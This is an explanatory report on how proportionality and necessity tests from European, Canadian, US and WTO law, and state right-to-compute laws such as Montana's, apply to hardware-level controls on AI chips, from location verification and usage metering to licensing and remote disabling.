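# Proportionality and necessity tests for hardware-level controls on AI compute

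## Hardware controls on AI chips and the four questions of a proportionality test

Hardware-level controls on AI compute are restrictions that act on the chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The mildest require only a signal that shows roughly where a chip is. The strictest designs would let a government turn a chip off remotely. Officials are interested in such controls because building the most capable systems takes large numbers of chips, and chips are easier to control than software. Chipmakers and their customers object to the loss of privacy and to the idea that someone else could turn off the chips. A proportionality test is a method for deciding between these positions by asking four questions in order, about a measure's aim, effect, alternatives and burden. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere use versions of it to review government actions, and a regulator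 can ask the same questions before writing a rule.

### Compute and AI chips

"Compute" is short for computing power. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. AI developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they run large amounts of text or other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot writes an answer. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but inferences are so numerous that they already took up most AI compute in 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A control that cannot distinguish training from inference will therefore burden the everyday use of finished products as well as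 the training runs that worry regulators.

For more than a decade, more compute has meant more capable models. The compute used to train notable systems grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Lawmakers have used training compute as a rough proxy for danger. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Both thresholds depended on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither government built an independent technical means of checking them.

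In this debate, an AI chip is a high-end processor for data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. The term excludes phones, laptops and gaming cards, though the strongest gaming cards are similar enough to make the line hard to draw. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. Developers of the leading systems buy them by the tens of thousands, and some clusters hold more than 100,000. A rule can therefore, in principle, apply to those buyers without affecting nearly all other computers.

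### Why governments look to chips

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable, the first of which is that it is detectable. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and draw over 100 megawatts of power. According to one estimate they cite, there were only about 140 of that size in 2023. Satellite images can show the building, but not whether the machines inside are training a language model or simulating the weather.

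Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same moment, and its owner can cut its power at any time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

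The third property is that compute is quantifiable, unlike the talent of a research team. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, would perform roughly 7.8 × 10^21 operations in ninety days at full speed. Ten thousand such chips would perform 7.8 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold and just below the old American one. Real clusters run well below full speed, so their totals would be lower.

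Lastly, few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. These shares are some years old, and O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started chip projects. But a built-in function is conceivable only because the industry is so concentrated that a government wanting a meter in every AI chip has to deal with just a handful of designers.

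None of this justifies a control. Sastry and colleagues concede that the four properties show only that governing compute is promising, not that it is *necessary*, and they argue for necessity separately. Several of the nineteen coauthors work at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues, in their summary, call suspicion on that account "healthy". The properties also weaken as algorithms improve and a given capability takes less compute. The protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 needed fewer than 10^23 operations, so a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones.

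### Limits on buyers and functions in the chip

A compute-based control is any rule that governs AI through access to computing power or its use. Most existing controls apply to people and firms. For example, the United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such a rule determines who may receive a chip, but it does not control the hardware after the sale.

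*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how exporters and officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip after it has left the country, so the government applies its controls to harmless users as well as dangerous ones. A smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one case CNAS recounts, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

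A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in the chip itself, or in its secure firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it), that reports on, verifies or limits how the chip is used. Such a function "travels with" the chip, as Sastry and colleagues put it, whoever owns it and wherever it ends up. O'Gara and colleagues include functions that need no new silicon because a firmware update could add them using security features the chip already has.

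Authors use terms differently. Ansari's list of twenty "hardware-level" mechanisms includes export controls, cloud billing records and identity checks on cloud customers, none of which changes anything in the chip. It is better to separate these from functions in the chip when testing proportionality, because a rule about buyers or customers is often the alternative that a chip function must be shown to improve on.

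In practice governments and companies combine the two. When Nvidia tightened its safeguards at the end of November 2026, it announced limits on the types and quantities of chips it would export and also required some overseas data centres to verify where their chips are with its tool Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A third kind of rule concerns renting. Some Chinese firms use Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres over the internet without taking possession of them. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill described in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would let the US Commerce Department regulate this practice.

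### From reporting to remote disabling

The functions that engineers have proposed for chips differ greatly in how much they restrict the owner. Ansari sorts them by their use to a government, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For a proportionality test, it is better to order them from least to most restrictive.

The first control is **reporting**, in which the chip, or software that reads its internal counters, passes on facts such as its identity, hours of activity or power draw. Many AI chips already collect such data to help engineers find faults. The owner can keep using the chip as before, but an owner who controls the software can falsify the report.

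**Verification** adds proof that outsiders can check. In *attestation*, the chip uses a secret cryptographic key from the factory to sign a statement about itself, such as that it is running unaltered firmware. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and no one can forge it without the secret key.

*Location verification* uses the same key to check where a chip is. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed response, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. A response after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server (half of 10 milliseconds, times 300,000 kilometres a second), and several servers together narrow the area. A slow response proves very little, because the cause may be distance or a congested network. Transformer's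 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning signals, the obvious alternative, do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The timing method identifies a region rather than a street address, which leaves the owner some privacy. Who runs the servers also matters, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report of September 2026 from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a certified third party.

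**Metering** counts the work a chip does. A protected counter records clock cycles, arithmetic operations or memory transfers, and the chip signs the total, so that a developer could prove that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. A meter alone does not stop any computation. It ranks above a location check because it continuously records the owner's activity, and because O'Gara and colleagues build a licensing system from a meter, a licence and a mechanism that slows the chip.

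A cap on chip-to-chip connections belongs between metering and licensing. The cap allows fast communication only within an approved group, which makes it hard to link thousands of chips for a large training run but doesn't affect smaller jobs.

Under **licensing**, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a signed digital key good for a set amount of computation. When the meter shows that this amount has been used, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari describes a design by researchers at the RAND Corporation in which it falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Each licence carries a serial number and the identity of one chip, so that the owner cannot use it twice or pass it on. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence, but licensing as a control on AI chips differs in who holds the keys and why they might withhold one.

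**Remote disabling** lets an outside authority make a chip useless. Many designs do this by refusing to renew a licence, so the category overlaps with licensing. The difference matters to owners because they know when a licence for a million chip-hours will run out, but can't predict when whoever controls an off-switch will decide to use it. They also depend on that party's computer security, since an intruder who gained control of the switch could shut down a data centre. Some designs also respond to tampering by blowing tiny fuses in the chip, which disables it permanently.

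The order has two weak points. It measures how far a function restricts use, which does not always match how far it intrudes on privacy. An offline licence can work without revealing anything about the owner's computations, while a detailed report on a training run restricts nothing but could expose trade secrets. A mild function can also become severe when combined with another. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), presents location data as a help to investigators, then describes a future in which regulators might use the same data to remotely lock chips found in forbidden places.

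These functions vary just as widely in how developed they are. Most of those at the upper end of the range are still designs, and according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), many chips now in use lack the firmware needed to add location checks or licences later.

### The four questions

1. **Is the aim legitimate?** The government must name a goal that it may properly pursue. Keeping advanced chips from a hostile army qualifies. Shielding a favoured company from competitors does not, whatever the official title of the rule. The aim also has to be specific, because "AI safety" is too broad for anyone to test a measure against it.
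2. **Is the measure suitable?** It must be able to advance the aim in fact. It need not achieve it completely.
3. **Is it necessary?** A measure fails here if a less restrictive one would achieve the aim equally well.
4. **Is the burden proportionate?** In this last stage, known as balancing, the regulator weighs what the measure gains against what it costs everyone affected. A measure can be the only one that works and still cost too much.

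Suppose a town council wants drivers to slow down outside a primary school and proposes to close the road. The aim is legitimate, and the closure is suitable because nobody can speed on a closed road. But speed bumps would slow the traffic just as well and leave the road open, so the closure fails on necessity. Now suppose the council has already tried bumps and cameras, and drivers still speed past the school. Closure is then necessary. But if that road is also the only quick way to the hospital, and ambulances would lose ten minutes, the closure fails at the last question. The verdict on the same proposal therefore depends on the facts about the town.

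The answer to the third question can depend on how strictly "equally well" is read. Suppose the bumps stop nine speeding drivers out of ten. On a strict reading, they do not work equally well, so the closure passes the third question and can fail only at balancing. On a looser reading, nine in ten is close enough, and the closure fails the third question. This issue comes up constantly in disputes about chips, because a determined evader can usually get round an audit or a reporting duty somewhat more easily than a lock built into the chip. A regulator who reads necessity strictly will therefore let many hardware controls through to the fourth question, and should apply that question carefully.

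Writers on compute often argue along these lines without naming the test. Heim and colleagues call compute controls "often a blunt tool" and want them confined to risks that justify *ex ante* measures, which act before any harm occurs. Their example is a harm so large that nobody could pay compensation for it afterwards. This is an argument about necessity, because liability is normally the less restrictive alternative but is inadequate for harms of that size. Sastry and colleagues make a balancing argument when they write that remote enforcement may be warranted only where the expected harm is extremely high.

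### Why hardware controls do not pass or fail as a class

Whether a location check is suitable depends on its aim. If the aim is to stop smuggling, the check can help, because a chip sold to a firm in Malaysia that turns up in China will give responses that don't fit its declared location, and investigators will have a lead. The same check is useless for stopping Chinese developers from renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, since the chip stays where it was declared and passes every check while the forbidden training run goes ahead. A meter might help with this second aim, provided that someone also knows who is renting the chip.

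The design of a hardware control matters as much as its function. CNAS illustrates this with two security devices from outside AI. Apple's Secure Enclave, a component in iPhones and MacBooks, ensures that only legitimate system software runs while protecting the customer's privacy. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip also had security as its stated purpose, but it contained a back door through which officials could read private data. Although both devices perform security functions in hardware, approving one is no reason to approve the other.

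The burden also depends on which chips a rule covers. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), Nvidia rejected remote off-switches outright and listed uses of its processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines. The company has sales to protect, and a rule limited to large data-centre clusters would not affect many of those devices. If a rule covered every graphics processor, though, the list fairly describes what could be shut down.

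Legislators have begun to treat the functions separately. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on location checks, may not be read as requiring a kill switch, according to the text its supporters quote in Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that one of the bill's co-sponsors, Illinois congressman Bill Foster, plans a separate, stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Each proposal needs its own answers to the four questions, because location checks could pass the test even if the licensing bill failed on necessity.

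Opponents can reasonably reply that the steps are connected in practice. Once chips carry secret keys, protected firmware and a channel to a government-approved server, the next restriction may need only an update. The assessment of the first step should count that possibility as part of the step's burden, and how much it matters depends on the engineering. The worry is serious if the firmware that reports a chip's location could also accept an order to shut down, and much weaker if the chip has no circuit or code that could carry out such an order and the owner can block later changes.

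## Legal tests that a hardware control could face

Judges developed most of the tests in this section in cases unrelated to computing, including a drug prosecution and disputes over a cable television channel and the sale of beef. The tests cover much the same ground as the four questions, but they differ over who must answer those questions, how good an alternative must be to defeat the measure, and when a court will ask the questions at all. A company that objects to a control on its chips must identify a right or a treaty rule that the control interferes with, and in some legal systems this is the hardest part of its case.

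### Proportionality in Europe and Canada

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, all EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a more specific test for measures that limit a Charter right. The limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary, and "genuinely meet" an objective of general interest or the need to protect other people's rights. A chip owner could invoke the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the right to property (Article 17). If the control collects personal data, the people concerned could invoke the rights to private life and data protection (Articles 7 and 8).

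The EU's Court of Justice set out the steps of the proportionality test in *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving growth hormones to livestock. A measure must be appropriate and necessary, the legislature must choose the least onerous of the suitable measures, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. But the Court added that where the legislature has to make political and economic choices, judges will overturn a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate", and it upheld the ban.

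The Court is much stricter about personal data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of customers' calls and messages, though not their content, for up to two years. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a proper aim and that the records would help. The directive failed on necessity because it covered practically everyone, suspected or not, and put too few limits on who could see the data. A chip function that logs who rented which processor, and when, would produce similar records.

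A government acting for national security must still meet the proportionality test, even though Article 4(2) of the Treaty leaves responsibility for national security with each member state. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that an order to telecom companies to retain data for national security must be proportionate, although a serious and present threat can justify wider retention for a limited time.

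Canada's version starts from section 1 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which permits only those limits that can be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The Supreme Court set out the test for this in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, and a statute presumed that anyone caught with a drug meant to sell it unless they proved otherwise. The Court required the government to prove that its objective was pressing and substantial, and then that the measure was rationally connected to that objective, impaired the right "as little as possible", and had proportionate effects. The presumption failed the rational connection requirement because possession of a small quantity is no evidence of dealing.

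Later judgments accepted that an alternative need not be quite as effective as the challenged measure. In *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), a religious community objected to photographs on driving licences, which the province wanted for a database against identity theft. The Court held that an alternative counts if it achieves the government's objective "in a real and substantial manner", even if not to exactly the same degree. It still upheld the photo requirement, by four votes to three, because any exemption would have left gaps in the database. Under this looser reading of "equally well", a lock that catches nearly all evaders could fail the test if an audit would catch most of them.

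Canadian courts apply the same steps to security measures. In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court struck down a procedure for detaining non-citizens on secret evidence, because lawyers with security clearance could have tested that evidence on the detainees' behalf.

### Strict scrutiny in the United States

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *United States v Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) shows how demanding this test can be. Scrambled pictures from sexually explicit cable channels sometimes came through, so Congress tried to protect children by requiring operators to scramble the channels completely or show them only at night. Another part of the law already let any household have a channel blocked on request, though few had asked. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because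 the government had not proved that the blocking option would fail even if customers knew about it.

US courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that burden a fundamental right or discriminate on grounds such as race. Most business regulation gets rational-basis review instead, under which a court upholds the law unless the challenger rules out every conceivable legitimate reason for it. The Supreme Court has not recognised a fundamental right to own or run computers, so a chip owner would probably argue from free speech. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted that computer source code can be protected speech. But a rule that applies to a chip whatever the code on it expresses would more likely face intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the government to choose the least restrictive means.

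American judges give considerable weight to official predictions about national security. In *TikTok v Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied and gave substantial respect to the government's assessment of the danger. The appeals court had upheld the law under strict scrutiny.

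### Trade law and its security exception

A chip control can also breach a country's trade obligations. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) excuses some measures that would otherwise violate the agreement, including those "necessary" to protect human life or health or to secure compliance with domestic law.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body defined "necessary" in *Korea – Beef* (2000). Korea made small shops choose between selling imported beef and selling domestic beef, so that they could not pass off the cheaper imports as Korean. The Appellate Body held that a "necessary" measure is "significantly closer to the pole of 'indispensable'" than to merely making a contribution. A tribunal weighs how much the measure contributes, how important the interest is and how far the measure restricts trade. Korea lost because it already dealt with similar frauds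 through record-keeping, inspections and fines, and could not show that these would fail for beef. A government that relies on audits in comparable industries would face the same argument if it required hardware controls on AI compute.

*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007) was more favourable to the regulator. Brazil had banned imports of used tyres with new treads because they soon become waste, and mosquitoes that carry dengue breed in waste tyres. The Appellate Body held that a ban can be necessary if it makes a material contribution to its aim. The complaining country must name an alternative that achieves the level of protection the regulating country has chosen. A merely theoretical option, such as one that costs far too much, doesn't count. Brazil's ban met the necessity test, but Brazil still lost because it exempted tyres from its partners in a regional trade bloc, and Article XX forbids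 arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination even in a necessary measure.

The security exception, GATT Article XXI, is looser. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in listed circumstances, which include war or another emergency in international relations and trade that supplies a military establishment. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, but then required only that the measure be a plausible response to it. In 2022, panels ruled against American steel tariffs because a worldwide glut of steel was not such an emergency. The United States kept the rulings from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. When China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December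 2022, the United States replied that the WTO is not the place to decide national security questions.

### The factors in American export law

In 2018 Congress passed what is now section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code. It directs several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, so that the Commerce Department can control their export. The departments must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how export controls may affect its development in the United States, and how effectively the controls would limit its spread to other countries. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. When the Commerce Department sets the level of control, it considers the likely end uses and end users, and the countries already subject to American export restrictions.

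These factors cover suitability and part of the burden. They don't require officials to choose the least restrictive measure or to consider the burden on a harmless customer in another country. A statement of policy in section 4811 comes closer to a necessity test, since it calls for export controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security and foreign policy. An exporter can make little use of either provision in court, because section 4821 exempts decisions under the statute from ordinary judicial review of agency action, though a constitutional claim remains possible. The department can also restrict a chip under its general powers over exports, without going through section 4817.

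### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, sets a test specifically for computing. Government actions that restrict the ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, called the same wording in a New Hampshire bill a strict scrutiny standard. Most of the wording does come from that standard, but "demonstrably" is not part of the usual American formula and is closer to section 1 of the Canadian Charter. The word suggests that the government must present evidence, although the act has no clause on the burden of proof.

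Much depends on the definitions:

- **Computational resources** are any tools or systems, digital or analog, that facilitate computation or the storage, transmission or use of data. An AI chip certainly qualifies, and an abacus seems to as well.
- **A compelling government interest** is an aim of the greatest importance for public protection, and it qualifies only if the government has no "less restrictive means" of reaching it. The necessity test is therefore inside the definition of the aim. The act lists four examples: risk policies for critical infrastructure run by AI, fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances caused by data centres. The list is open, so a state could argue for others.
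- **Government actions** are laws, rules, permits, conditions and similar measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of computational resources by their owner or the owner's invitees.
- **A government entity** is a state or local body. The definition does not include the federal government.

The operative section covers restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", an ambiguous phrase whose singular verb fits nothing before it. *Right to compute* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025) keeps this wording. The phrase may mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, or that the act covers only the restrictions that do. On the narrower reading, an owner would first have to prove an infringement, and the act would add little to the rights Montanans already had. The word "citizens'" also leaves some doubt about whether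 the act protects companies, which own nearly all AI chips.

Some published accounts describe a stricter act than the one Montana passed. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) quotes the standard as limited to interests "in public health or safety" and reports a duty to build in a shutdown mechanism. *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (Lee and Castro, 2025) describes a duty to let human operators take control in an emergency. The enrolled text contains neither the limit nor these duties. It requires only that operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI have a reasonable risk management policy, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this.

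### The model law and bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, publishes a nearly identical text, the *Right to Compute Act*. It has the same operative sentence and definition of a compelling interest, but omits the duty to write a risk policy. ALEC featured the model in a March 2026 toolkit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Bills elsewhere have progressed slowly.

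New Hampshire legislators tried twice to establish a right to compute. A constitutional amendment with no exceptions in its text failed on a voice vote in the House on 7 January 2026 (LegiScan, *Relating to the right to compute*, 2025). An ordinary bill, HB 1124, then cleared a House committee 15–0 and passed the House in March, but the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May and it did not become law (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). The bill went further than Montana's by protecting a person's privacy "regarding such resources" as well as property and expression (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, *Relative to the right to compute*, 2026).

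Ohio's HB 392 is weaker than Montana's law. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as reported from committee, restrains state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the legislature. A restriction must be "narrowly tailored", but the bill does not mention "demonstrably necessary". It defines a compelling interest as one that the government cannot achieve "without burdening the lawful use of computational resources". The government would therefore have to prove that some burden is unavoidable, but not, as in Montana, that no less burdensome measure would work. The Mackinac Center urged the committee to adopt Montana's definition instead. The committee reported an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, and the House had not voted on it by August.

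A South Carolina bill introduced in January 2026 was still in a House committee that March, in the last year of a two-year session. A 2025 Idaho bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that disrupt the development or use of AI, but it stopped in committee.

### How far such a statute reaches

Montana's act cannot affect the controls that matter most for AI chips, because export rules and a national licensing scheme would be federal, and valid federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution. The act also includes a clause disclaiming any effect on federal laws. If the Commerce Department ordered a Montana company to verify the location of its chips, the company could not use the act to resist the order.

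The act also does not bind Montana's future legislators. They can amend or repeal it by an ordinary vote, or pass a chip law that conflicts with it, and courts generally give effect to the later and more specific statute. Judges, who decide what the state constitution means, may disagree with the legislature's declaration that the right is already part of the constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. The act protects only "lawful" computing, so the legislature could also remove some kind of computing from its protection by making it a crime. A constitutional amendment like the one New Hampshire rejected would have been much harder to get around.

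The act still restrains agencies, counties and towns, which cannot rewrite a state statute. This may matter a good deal for local rules on data centres. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that critics warn large corporations could benefit most, while residents are fighting data centres over power prices and the environment. The act allows rules against nuisances. The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) supports that bill but argues for narrowing the nuisance exception, because hostile towns might use it to extract money from data centres after construction.

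Supporters of right-to-compute laws care most about the burden of proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Pluribus News in *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that such a law "essentially reverses the burden of proof", so that innovators are innocent until proven guilty. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to compute explained*, want government to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They treat California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have set duties for AI models partly by training compute, as an example of infringement. On that view, nearly every hardware control is suspect because it acts on capacity before anyone has done harm. Montana's law is more moderate because it allows a rule based on capacity if the state can show that the rule is necessary. The state might be able to show this for a harm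 too large to compensate afterwards.

Opponents think the burden is in the wrong place. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, told Pluribus News that the idea was "deeply out of touch" with a public that wants regulation. Written testimony on New Hampshire's HB 1124 was 96 to 11 against the bill, according to Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026). But people who submit testimony are not a representative sample of the public, and the Mackinac Center reports that nearly all the speakers at Ohio's hearings were in favour.

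### The standards compared

| Standard | Who bears the burden of proof | How a court or official judges alternatives | Deference on national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU proportionality | The public authority must justify a limit on a right; where the legislature has wide discretion, the challenger must in practice show a manifest error | The least onerous of the suitable measures; strict for personal data, lenient for economic policy | Considerable, but the measure must still be proportionate |
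| Canada, *Oakes* | The challenger proves that the measure limits a right; the government proves the rest | An alternative counts if it achieves the aim in a real and substantial way | Some; the government must still show minimal impairment |
| US strict scrutiny | The government, once strict scrutiny applies | The government must prove that a plausible, less restrictive alternative would be less effective | High for predictions about foreign threats |
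| WTO necessity (Article XX) | The regulating state; the complainant must name alternatives | An alternative must be reasonably available and reach the state's chosen level of protection | None as such; the state can turn to Article XXI |
| WTO security exception | The state that invokes it | No comparison; the measure need only be a plausible response | Very high once a listed circumstance exists |
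| US export law, section 4817 | Nobody in court; officials must consider the listed factors | No duty to choose the least restrictive measure | Almost complete |
| Montana's act | The text is silent, but "demonstrably" points to the government | No less restrictive means may be able to achieve the interest | Not addressed; federal measures are outside the act |

### A duty to fit usage meters

Suppose a government requires every data centre with more than 1,000 AI chips to fit a usage meter to each chip. The meter counts operations and signs the total. It can't slow the chip down, and it records nothing about the work or the customer. Operators send the totals to a regulator every quarter and may not run a chip without a meter. The aim is to find large training runs that developers haven't declared. Assume that the main alternative, company reports with random audits, would uncover eight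 undeclared runs in ten, and that meters would uncover nine.

The duty would probably survive a legal challenge if it were an EU regulation. It limits the freedom to conduct a business, and perhaps the right to property, but the Court of Justice gives legislators the most latitude on those rights. Audits would miss twice as many runs, so the legislature could reasonably conclude that they are less effective. The operators would have to show that this judgment was manifestly wrong.

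Canadian operators might never reach the *Oakes* test, because the Canadian Charter does not protect property. They could argue that compulsory readings are an unreasonable search, but the Supreme Court has let tax officials demand business records without a warrant, reasoning that a regulated business can expect little privacy in them. If a court found that the duty limited a Charter right, the meter would be more likely to fail than in Europe. A judge could decide that covering eight in ten runs achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner, and that covering the extra run doesn't justify hardware in every chip.

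In the United States, an act of Congress to the same effect would most likely get rational-basis review and pass easily. The figures matter only if the operators persuade a court to apply strict scrutiny. Even then they support the government's case, since an alternative has to be at least as effective. But after *Playboy* the government would have to prove its figures, including how well audits would work with proper funding.

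Under trade law, a hardware requirement's legality would depend mainly on whether it treats foreign and domestic products alike, so exempting chips designed at home would make it hard to defend. A rule about how a product must be built is a technical regulation, and the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids such rules if they restrict trade more than necessary. The complaining country has to prove the breach. If the regulating country has chosen to catch nine runs in ten, audits would not count as an alternative because they fall short of that level. The security exception would help little, because an ordinary peacetime safety rule doesn't fit the circumstances it lists.

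Section 4817 does not apply to a domestic requirement. It could apply if the Commerce Department required the same meter for export of the chip. Officials would then weigh the requirement's effect on American industry and on the spread of the technology, but they would not be formally required to consider a foreign buyer's objection that audits would work nearly as well.

The meter is most likely to fail under Montana's act, if a state agency or a county imposes it. The parties would first dispute whether the meter restricts anything. The agency would argue that the chip does everything it did before, so its "common or intended use" is unaffected. The operators would answer that they may not run an unmetered chip, which is a condition on use. Their argument seems better, because the definition explicitly mentions conditions. The agency would then have to explain why audits can't achieve its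 interest, and the answer depends on how it describes that interest. If the interest is finding undeclared runs, audits mostly achieve it, but they don't if it is finding nine in ten of those runs, and a court may suspect that the agency chose that number to fit the meter. The agency would have an easier case under Ohio's HB 392, because it would only have to show that its aim required some burden on computing, and audits also burden the operators.

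A small design change, such as having the meter also log which customer rented each chip, would alter these results. Some customers are individuals, so the Court of Justice would review the duty much more strictly, as it did with the telecom records. New Hampshire's HB 1124 would have covered the log as an intrusion on privacy, even if the meter restricted nothing. Montana's act protects property and expression but not privacy, so the log would add little to the operators' case. An individual customer would have a stronger claim under Montana's constitution, which since 1972 has protected individual privacy unless the state shows a compelling interest.

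## Whether a hardware control would reduce the stated risk

Nobody knows what share of undeclared training runs a real hardware control, such as a usage meter, would catch, so a regulator has to judge whether the control would work before anyone has built it. A high share, such as nine in ten, would make a requirement to fit the meters easy to defend. Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher who co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, recommends starting with a threat model, then setting the desired assurance, and only then choosing a mechanism. The threat model describes who might do harm, how, and with what resources. The desired assurance is how sure the government needs to be that it has prevented or detected the harm.

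Enthusiasts for a technology tend to start from something a chip could do, such as counting its operations, and then look for a problem it might solve. Starting from the threat, as Heim does, also deals with the first two questions of a proportionality test together. An official who writes down the threat has to name the aim, and can then ask whether the mechanism would give enough assurance against that threat.

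### Three aims and the assurance they need

A government may want a hardware control to slow a rival state that has engineers, money, intelligence services and perhaps its own chip factories. This aim is legitimate if the concern is military rather than commercial. The government can accept modest assurance that the control will work, because delaying the rival's systems or making them more expensive serves the aim even if thousands of chips evade the control.

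Detecting undeclared training is a legitimate aim only where someone has a duty to declare it. How much assurance is needed depends on who might be hiding a training run. A fair chance of detection may be enough to keep a domestic company honest, because it has offices, staff and shareholders. Two rival states that had agreed to limit training would each want much stronger evidence that the other was complying. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such an agreement, under which states would ban training above a compute threshold and gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that this much monitoring is less useful to governments that settle for lower assurance, for instance by relying on legal liability.

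Few people would object to stopping someone from misusing an existing model, for example to write malware or plan a chemical attack. But this is hard, because a single successful attack can be a disaster and the attacker doesn't need a data centre. According to Barnett, developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train a leading model, while a cluster of only a few can run it.

### How ready the mechanisms are

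Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 gives the most systematic account of which mechanisms engineers could build. Ansari reviewed the policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026 and merged overlapping proposals into twenty mechanisms. The taxonomy grades each one on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a proven system. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious grade. Some mechanisms have two grades because their simpler versions are closer to use.

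| Grade | Readiness level | State of the technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof-of-training, off-switches |
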